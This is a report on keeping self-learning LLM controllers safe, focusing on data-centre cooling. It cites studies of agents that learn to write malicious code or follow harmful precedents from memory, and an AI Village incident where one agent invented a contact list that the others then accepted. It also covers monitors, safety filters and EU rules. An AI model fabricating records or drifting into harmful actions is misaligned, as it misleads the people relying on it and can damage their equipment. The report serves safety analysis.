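Once a lesson is in use, the easiest safeguard to add is a sentence in the agent's prompt. To counter misevolution, Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references instead of rules. They also added an instruction to the workflow's combining step to avoid harmful answers.

| Harmful behaviour | Before learning | After learning | After learning, with the warning |
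|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent with memory writes malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Agent follows a harmful precedent in its memory | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Optimised workflow writes malicious code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The warnings reversed between a fifth and two-fifths of the increase. The memory warning did not visibly hurt the coding agent's performance on ordinary problems, as it still solved 60% of 50. Shao and colleagues also gave a model that had trained on its own data brief safety training with 1,000 examples. This raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to only 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on its own data.

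Warnings worked much better when agents were considering outside software. When Shao and colleagues asked agents to judge a project's safety before adopting it, refusals of malicious projects rose from 7.3% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.7% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects, and weaker models improved less. The warning in *Mind Viruses* did better still, but it would not catch a false lesson about a setpoint, because such a lesson contains no instruction to copy it. Telling a controller to treat the lesson only as a reference also doesn't supply the missing information that the servers warm slowly.

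A second model can monitor the first, which helps most if the two make different mistakes. If each of two judges wrongly passes 9.3% of bad runs and their errors are unrelated, both will pass about 0.9% of bad runs. If they pass the same bad runs, the second judge adds nothing. In the wheat simulation, the agent that proposed a dose and the agent that reviewed it both ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, so they may well have been prone to the same mistakes.

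When Wang, Dong and colleagues tested judges from a different model family, MemGuard kept its lead over the strongest earlier memory system in all eight comparisons. This shows that such a judge can work, but not that it catches more errors than a judge from the same family. Using different models also doesn't help if they all get their readings from the same badly placed temperature probe. A monitor that compares each reading with the twin's prediction without using a language model would be more independent of the agents.

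Deliberate variety between sites protects against many of them making the same mistake at once. In the example of 50 sites that all cut load above €200 per megawatt-hour, the software could instead give each site a random threshold between €150 and €250. A price move from €199 to €201 would then trigger one site on average instead of all 50. Each site gives up a little money, because its threshold is no longer the best one. An operator can also withhold the lesson from a few sites, which then serve as a comparison and as a reserve without the lesson's faults. With too much variety, agents may reach different conclusions and fail to coordinate.

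A person can be required to approve each lesson before it takes effect. Shao and colleagues recommend human approval for high-stakes actions and human review of any change to an agent's goals or safety limits, but they tested neither measure. The controller makes 96 decisions a day, so a person can realistically review new lessons but not every action. A reviewer who sees only "energy down, servers at 35.2 °C" would probably approve the false saving too, so reviewers need the provenance record as much as the software does.

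### A slow LLM above a fast controller

Any of these checks can fail, so the plant has to remain safe when a bad lesson gets through. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey covering power grids, vehicles, robots and communication networks, recommends dividing the work by speed. The LLM acts as a slow supervisor that sets goals, limits or operating modes every few seconds or minutes. Between updates, a fast conventional controller that engineers have already proved stable runs the equipment.

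At time t_k, the LLM returns settings θ(t_k), such as a temperature target. Until its next answer, the fast controller computes the action u from the plant's current state x and those settings:

u(t) = κ(x(t), θ(t_k))

If a call to the LLM fails, the previous settings stay in force. Du and Chan treat this like a lost message in a control network, and the LLM's thinking time like a transmission delay, because control theory already has methods for both. They treat a confident wrong answer as a disturbance, like a gust of wind pushing on a drone. The LLM's settings are then the ideal settings θ\* plus an error δ:

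θ = θ\* + δ

The template makes two main assumptions. One concerns the size of the error:

P(‖δ‖ > ε) ≤ β(ε)

For any size ε, the probability that the error exceeds it is at most β(ε), which should be small for large errors. The other is that the plant with ideal settings is input-to-state stable:

‖x(t)‖ ≤ b(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest disturbance so far)

Here ‖x(t)‖ is the plant's distance from its target state. The term b depends on where the plant started and fades to zero with time, and γ grows with the size of the disturbance. The plant therefore recovers from a bad start, and a limited disturbance can push it only a limited distance off target. The fast controller must also respond smoothly, so that a small error in the settings causes only a small error in the action.

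If all this holds, the plant stays within some distance of its target, and that distance grows with the LLM's error and the time between its answers. For the slow servers, the final temperature changes one for one with the temperature the setpoint aims at. So if the ideal is 38 °C and the LLM is never more than 1.5 °C off, the servers never settle above 39.5 °C.

Du and Chan call this "a design template, not a theorem", because each system has to satisfy the assumptions in its own way. The first assumption is the weakest. An LLM can be as confident when wrong as when right, so its confidence doesn't indicate β. Du and Chan consider bounding the error the most important open theoretical problem in the field, and they found almost no published stability proofs for systems with an LLM in the loop.

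### If the LLM keeps changing

Learning makes the bound harder to establish. Du and Chan's condition lets the error vary over time but keeps β constant, so the same β must cover every version of the agent. Errors measured in March don't guarantee that the bound holds for a version that has since added 200 lessons.

Conformal prediction can put statistical limits on an LLM's mistakes. It uses past cases to calibrate how uncertain a planner must be before it defers to a person. The standard guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, and a lesson that changes the planner's answers can break that assumption.

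Learning can also make errors repeat. If 1% of decisions are badly wrong, independently of one another, a controller making 96 decisions a day has a 62% chance of at least one such error on any given day. The slow servers can tolerate a single error, because 15 minutes of heating towards 44 °C raises their temperature by only 1.2 °C. But a stored lesson can produce the same error at every step, which would take the servers past 40 °C in under two hours. An error probability for each decision does not capture this risk without information about how errors cluster.

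An operator could remeasure the rate of serious errors after each promoted lesson, but this is slow. It takes about 300 decisions without a serious error, made under varied conditions, to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%. At 96 decisions a day, that is about three days per lesson.

The alternative is to enforce a bound with fixed software. If the software lets the LLM choose only settings that aim for between 30 and 39 °C, the LLM's error can't exceed 9 °C, whichever version is running and whatever it has learned. The result may still be wasteful, and the LLM could cause trouble by switching repeatedly between permitted settings. Du and Chan note that researchers have largely not analysed stability when an LLM triggers changes of mode.

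### A safety filter at 34 °C

A fixed range takes no account of how hot the servers are now. A safety filter does. It is a program without a language model that blocks or corrects any action that would take the plant outside its limits. Du and Chan describe a kind based on a control barrier function, a formula that measures the remaining distance to the limit. For the servers, this is the margin

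h = 40 − T

The filter restricts how quickly the margin below the temperature limit may shrink. Suppose the limit is 40 °C and each 15-minute step may use up at most 10% of the remaining margin. At 34 °C the margin is 6 °C, so the next reading may be at most 34.6 °C.

To apply this, the filter needs a model of the plant. With a two-hour time constant, the servers make 11.75% of the remaining change in 15 minutes. If the setpoint would eventually bring them to S, the rule requires

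34 + 0.1175 × (S − 34) ≤ 34.6

so S can be at most about 39.1 °C. The proposed setpoint leads to 44 °C and would give a reading of 35.2 °C, so the filter refuses it. It can then substitute the nearest setpoint that the rule allows, which still saves some energy. The table shows what happens if the controller keeps asking for 44 °C and always receives the most the filter allows.

| Time | Servers with the filter | Highest final temperature allowed | Servers without the filter |
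|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 34.0 °C | 39.1 °C | 34.0 °C |
| 15 minutes | 34.6 °C | 39.2 °C | 35.2 °C |
| 1 hour | 36.1 °C | 39.4 °C | 37.9 °C |
| 4 hours | 38.9 °C | 39.8 °C | 42.6 °C |

The servers approach 40 °C but never reach it. The 10% limit is a design choice. If each step could use up half the margin, the filter would let the 44 °C setpoint through until the servers reached about 38.8 °C, and would then depend on the cooling equipment to respond quickly.

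### What the filter misses

The filter's protection depends on the accuracy of its model. Suppose scale on a heat exchanger makes the servers settle 3 °C hotter than the filter predicts. If the controller always takes the maximum the filter allows, the servers reach 40.2 °C after two and a half hours, although every approved step met the rule according to the model. The first reading would already be a clue, at about 34.95 °C instead of 34.6 °C. A filter that assumed an error of up to 3 °C from the start would keep the servers under the limit, but it would allow a final temperature of only 36.1 °C at the first step and lose much of the saving.

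The filter also leaves the false lesson in place. The controller can propose 44 °C at every step and receive a safer setpoint each time, and the software will keep recording successes for the lesson unless it counts each correction as a failure. The lesson could then spread to a site whose filter has a worse model. The filter can't enforce limits it doesn't contain, such as pump wear.

The wheat simulation by Kaushik and colleagues shows that a guard's protection depends on what it checks. In one example of daily feedback, the Reflection Agent advises the Revision Agent to "reject irrigation while soil moisture is adequate", although the Revision Agent can only change the size of a dose. A fixed guard then checks that the action is valid, eligible and within the permitted amounts, such as the limit of 8 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare at a time.

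These checks can stop a garbled command or an absurd single dose, but they may not stop a reasonable dose given too often. The trained policy in the same study chose from the same list of doses and put 632 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare on a failing crop. A seasonal limit in the guard would have prevented that. Kaushik and colleagues don't report how often the Revision Agent or the guard changed an action, so it's unknown how much either contributed to the harvest.

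Filters on separate controllers can each allow an action even though the combined actions break a plant-wide limit. Suppose ten groups of servers share a coolant loop that can deliver 200 kilograms per second, and each group's filter allows up to 30. On a hot afternoon, all ten groups approach 40 °C and every filter sets the flow to the full 30. That adds up to 300, so the loop can deliver only 20 to each group. Each group then gets less cooling than its filter predicted, at the time when its margin is smallest.

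Du and Chan therefore recommend checks on the whole network as well as a filter for each agent. For the shared transformer, a network check could add up the controllers' corrections and refuse any lesson that would push the total too high. In the systems they reviewed, the only multi-agent pattern with a real safety guarantee was one in which LLMs propose actions and a proven filter approves or corrects them. In some drone swarms, for example, a fixed program corrects the planned flight paths to prevent collisions. The equivalent for the coolant loop would be one program that receives all ten requests before any valve moves, with a rule for which computing jobs to pause when the requests total more than 200.

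## Who approves and answers for a controller that keeps changing?

Engineers test and approve a controller before it runs a cooling plant, and their approval covers the version they tested. Suppose they approve an LLM controller in March, when its memory is empty. By September it has stored 200 lessons, 150 of them from plants that belong to other companies. Nobody has tested the September version as a whole, and the engineers know little about the other companies' plants.

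Regulators usually handle changing products by asking how much a product can change before it counts as a new one. The most detailed AI rules on this are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act. Most of its duties fall on the providers of "high-risk" systems, the companies that develop and supply them.

### Which controllers the EU rules cover

The Act's high-risk uses include critical infrastructure, which covers AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act's preamble gives the fire-alarm controls of cloud computing centres as an example. A controller for a power network or a large data centre could therefore fall into this category, but a farm irrigation controller probably would not.

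Whether the high-risk rules apply to a controller depends largely on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, narrowed that term. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation or automation no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. An LLM that only saves energy, while a fixed safety filter beneath it keeps the servers cool, might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules. That may be reasonable, since the filter provides the protection, but the Act's rules on learning would then not apply to the LLM.

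If the controller does count as critical infrastructure, the company that makes it also approves it. Under paragraph 2 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, this company, the provider, checks the controller against the Act's requirements without involving an outside body. This check is called a conformity assessment. The Commission can change this arrangement later.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need outside safety certification. The amendment did not postpone Article 43, but the article has little effect until the high-risk classification applies.

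Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A learning controller installed in November 2027 would be a hard case because the amendment does not specify whether new lessons change its design. A few text entries in memory probably wouldn't, but new tools or a new division of work between the agents might.

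Chillers and pumps may also come under the EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027. The regulation's list of safety components already includes some with "self-evolving behaviour", according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). CERRE is a think tank, and Apple and Microsoft are among the members that contributed to the series. The July amendment took AI in machinery out of most of the AI Act, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues argue in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that relying on other product laws leads to a classification that neglects risks specific to AI.

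### Changes agreed in advance

A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128 adds that the provider must also have assessed those changes at that point.

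For the cooling controller, such a description might allow any lesson that keeps the servers' final temperature between 30 and 39 °C, if its trial lasted at least six hours, and forbid any lesson that changes the safety filter or switches off the backup pump. A lesson to run the coolant 1 °C warmer on cool nights would fit this description, but a lesson to leave the backup pump off would fall outside it, and adopting it would probably require a new assessment.

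The provider can't list the lessons in advance, because the controller has not learned them yet. Even if the provider could, 20 lessons that may each be in force or not make more than a million combinations. It can instead assess a set of limits. Wide limits require more evidence at the start but avoid repeated assessments later. CERRE describes the choice as a strategic one for providers.

Limits set in advance cover only what people thought of when they wrote them. The desert lesson of setting the tower water to 21 °C could satisfy every temperature limit in the document and still run a coastal site's fans at full speed all afternoon. If nobody considered humidity at the first assessment, the document would have no rule about it.

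Article 15(4) of the Act addresses learning more directly. For systems that keep learning, providers must design them to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for later decisions, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The false cooling lesson fits this pattern, since the controller records a premature success and then relies on it. However, it is unclear whether "biased" covers an error about temperature, and the article does not specify which measures are enough.

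Providers must also monitor their systems in use. According to the Act's preamble in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the law, this monitoring matters especially for systems that keep learning. Providers must report serious incidents, including serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An afternoon of wasted fan power would fall well below that threshold, so the authorities would probably find out that a controller had learned something wrong only after it had caused major damage.

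CERRE also describes how an approved change in one system can disrupt another. In its hypothetical hospital, one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery, and two others use the score to advise on anaesthetics and to set alarm thresholds on the ward. The scoring system's provider updates its model within a plan it declared in advance, so the update needs no new assessment. But the scores now mean something slightly different, and the ward system may miss deteriorating patients even though it has not changed. In a cooling plant, a tower controller could learn to supply warmer water, within its approved limits, to a cabinet controller that engineers had tested only with cooler water.

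Outside the EU, plant operators can follow voluntary principles that the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries published in December 2025. The principles cover the use of AI in operational technology, the equipment and software that run physical processes. The agencies advise against letting LLMs make safety decisions and recommend that operators test AI continuously, keep people responsible for safety and plan for the AI to fail. The principles do not set up an approval procedure for learned changes.

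Another approach is to regulate the equipment instead of the controller. The proposed Dutch grid rule would limit how fast large generating units respond to prices, whatever lessons their controllers had learned, so it could be enforced without reading those lessons.

### When one company's lesson damages another's plant

Suppose two companies buy cooling controllers from the same vendor, which runs a shared memory for its customers. Company A's server temperatures settle within minutes of any change. Its controller tries a warmer coolant setpoint for 15 minutes, measures safe temperatures, and stores the lesson that the setpoint is safe, which is true at that plant. Company B has a large tank of chilled water, so its servers warm slowly, as in the example of the false saving. Its controller adopts the lesson, the servers exceed their temperature limit within two hours, and several fail.

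If one company owned both plants, this would be the setting that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. They identify six ways in which agents under one organisation can fail together:

- One agent's errors spread through the others and grow.
- Agents misread or lose information when they communicate.
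- Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs.
- Agents reinforce one another's mistakes instead of checking independently.
- Agents make wrong assumptions about what the others know or intend.
- Agents that each pursue a sensible goal produce a poor result overall.

The server damage fits several of these. The lesson left out that A's plant responds quickly, and B's controller wrongly treated A's experience as applicable to its own plant. If both controllers ran on the same model, both might accept 15 minutes as a long enough trial. Reid and colleagues sum up the general problem as "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

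The report recommends testing in stages that gradually increase the possible harm. Tests should combine simulation, operational data, comparison with a baseline and deliberate attempts to make the system fail, because no single method is dependable enough. A company that owned both plants could order all these tests and halt the lesson at any stage. The report helps the company find and analyse risks, but leaves it to decide which are acceptable.

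When two companies are involved, neither has that authority over the other. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, extend the analysis to agents that cross organisational boundaries. They sort systems by the weakest governance shared by any two interacting agents. One organisation may control every agent, several organisations may accept shared rules, or there may be no common authority.

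A company can misjudge which of these applies to it. Reid and colleagues warn that a system designed to deal with people changes category when a customer or supplier uses an agent instead. Company B might likewise think its controller is entirely its own, although A's controller influences it through the vendor's memory. If the vendor's contracts set common rules, the two companies are in the middle category, and the contracts determine who may do what.

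After the damage, investigators would need records from all three parties.

| Question | Answer in this case | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the lesson? | Company A's controller | A separate identity for each agent, tied to a named person |
| Who promoted it? | The vendor's software | The promotion rule in force that day and the length of the trial |
| Who could have refused it? | A, by not sharing; the vendor, before promotion; B, before use | The result of each check, or the fact that nobody ran one |
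| What did B's controller do with it? | Raised the setpoint | The lesson as retrieved, the controller's interpretation and the command |

Reid and colleagues recommend all the identity and logging measures this would require. The first row requires each controller to have its own identity, because if they all write to the memory through one shared account, the log will show only that some customer's agent wrote the lesson. They also recommend recording how an agent interpreted what it received, because a log of messages alone won't show where a wrong assumption began.

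An incident in 2025 shows what can happen when a shared record lacks an author and evidence. Four agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organising an event, and one of them invented a contact list of 93 people. A second agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, while people repeatedly told them that it did not exist. A label stating who created the file and on what evidence would have distinguished it from a real export.

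Complete records would show what happened in the cooling case, but not who should answer for it. Company A's lesson was accurate, and A knew nothing about B's tank. The vendor knew, or could have known, that the trial had lasted 15 minutes and that its customers' plants differed. Company B knew its servers warmed slowly, and let outside lessons change its setpoints without a check. On these facts, the vendor should answer for promoting the lesson without its conditions, and B for using it unchecked.

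Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, so that it does not depend on finding one decisive mistake afterwards. Sometimes there is no such mistake, as when two lessons from different companies are each safe alone but overheat the servers together. Even with a perfect log, investigators could then trace the damage only to the two lessons jointly. A contract would still assign the loss if it made B responsible for everything its controller adopts and the vendor responsible for everything the vendor promotes.

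They also argue that an agent should never treat another agent's output as proof of permission, and should check each sensitive action against the authority of the organisation it works for. B's controller would then treat a lesson in the vendor's memory as a suggestion, and would need B's permission before using it to change a setpoint.

The AI Act would help B only in part, even if the controller counted as high-risk. If B itself loaded other companies' lessons and this substantially modified the controller, B would become its provider. The vendor would then have to give B technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failure modes, and grant access for testing. Providers must also have written agreements with suppliers of tools, services or components, setting out the information and help the provider needs. A commercial pool of lessons looks like such a service, though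 the Act does not mention one. Suppliers that publish tools or services under a free and open-source licence are exempt, so a public library of lessons might not have to give B any information or help.

The July amendment added fines for breaking these duties. But CERRE finds that a company that modifies a system has no direct duty to notify the original provider, so the vendor might never learn what B had added. The fines would not pay for B's servers, so B would have to seek compensation under its contract or general liability law.

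### Approving every lesson or only the limits

Requiring a person to approve every lesson would give up much of the benefit of learning, even though it looks like the safest rule. If 50 sites each proposed one lesson a week and each review took two hours, the reviews would take 100 hours a week, which is the work of nearly three full-time engineers. A lesson about heatwaves that waited two weeks for approval might arrive after the heatwave was over.

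The reviews could also become worthless. Reid and colleagues describe how people who face a constant stream of requests start to trust the system's output and approve by reflex. They suggest capping each reviewer's workload and letting automatic rules handle actions that are low-risk and reversible. They also recommend adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. A plant could use the false saving as a test by submitting a lesson based on a 15-minute trial and counting how many engineers ask how slowly the servers warm.

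CERRE warns that a strict reading of "substantial modification" would discourage companies from improving their systems for fear of another assessment. Its industry members would benefit from a looser reading, but the concern is reasonable, since delaying a correction can also do harm. CERRE also acknowledges the opposite risk, that small updates can add up to a large change without any one of them prompting a new assessment. For example, twenty lessons that each let the servers run 0.25 °C warmer add up to 5 °C. It therefore suggests that regulators consider periodically checking whether many small updates amount to a substantial modification, while noting that this would add to companies' costs.

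Such a check needs a way to measure how much the controller has changed. The EU's Joint Research Centre has proposed comparing a general-purpose model's capabilities, or its answers to individual questions, before and after a modification. An operator could replay 1,000 recorded situations through the March and September versions of a controller and count how often their setpoints differ by more than 1 °C. If the share exceeded a level agreed at the first assessment, the controller would need a new assessment. The comparison would not show which version was safer, and it would miss differences that appear only in weather that has not yet occurred at the plant.
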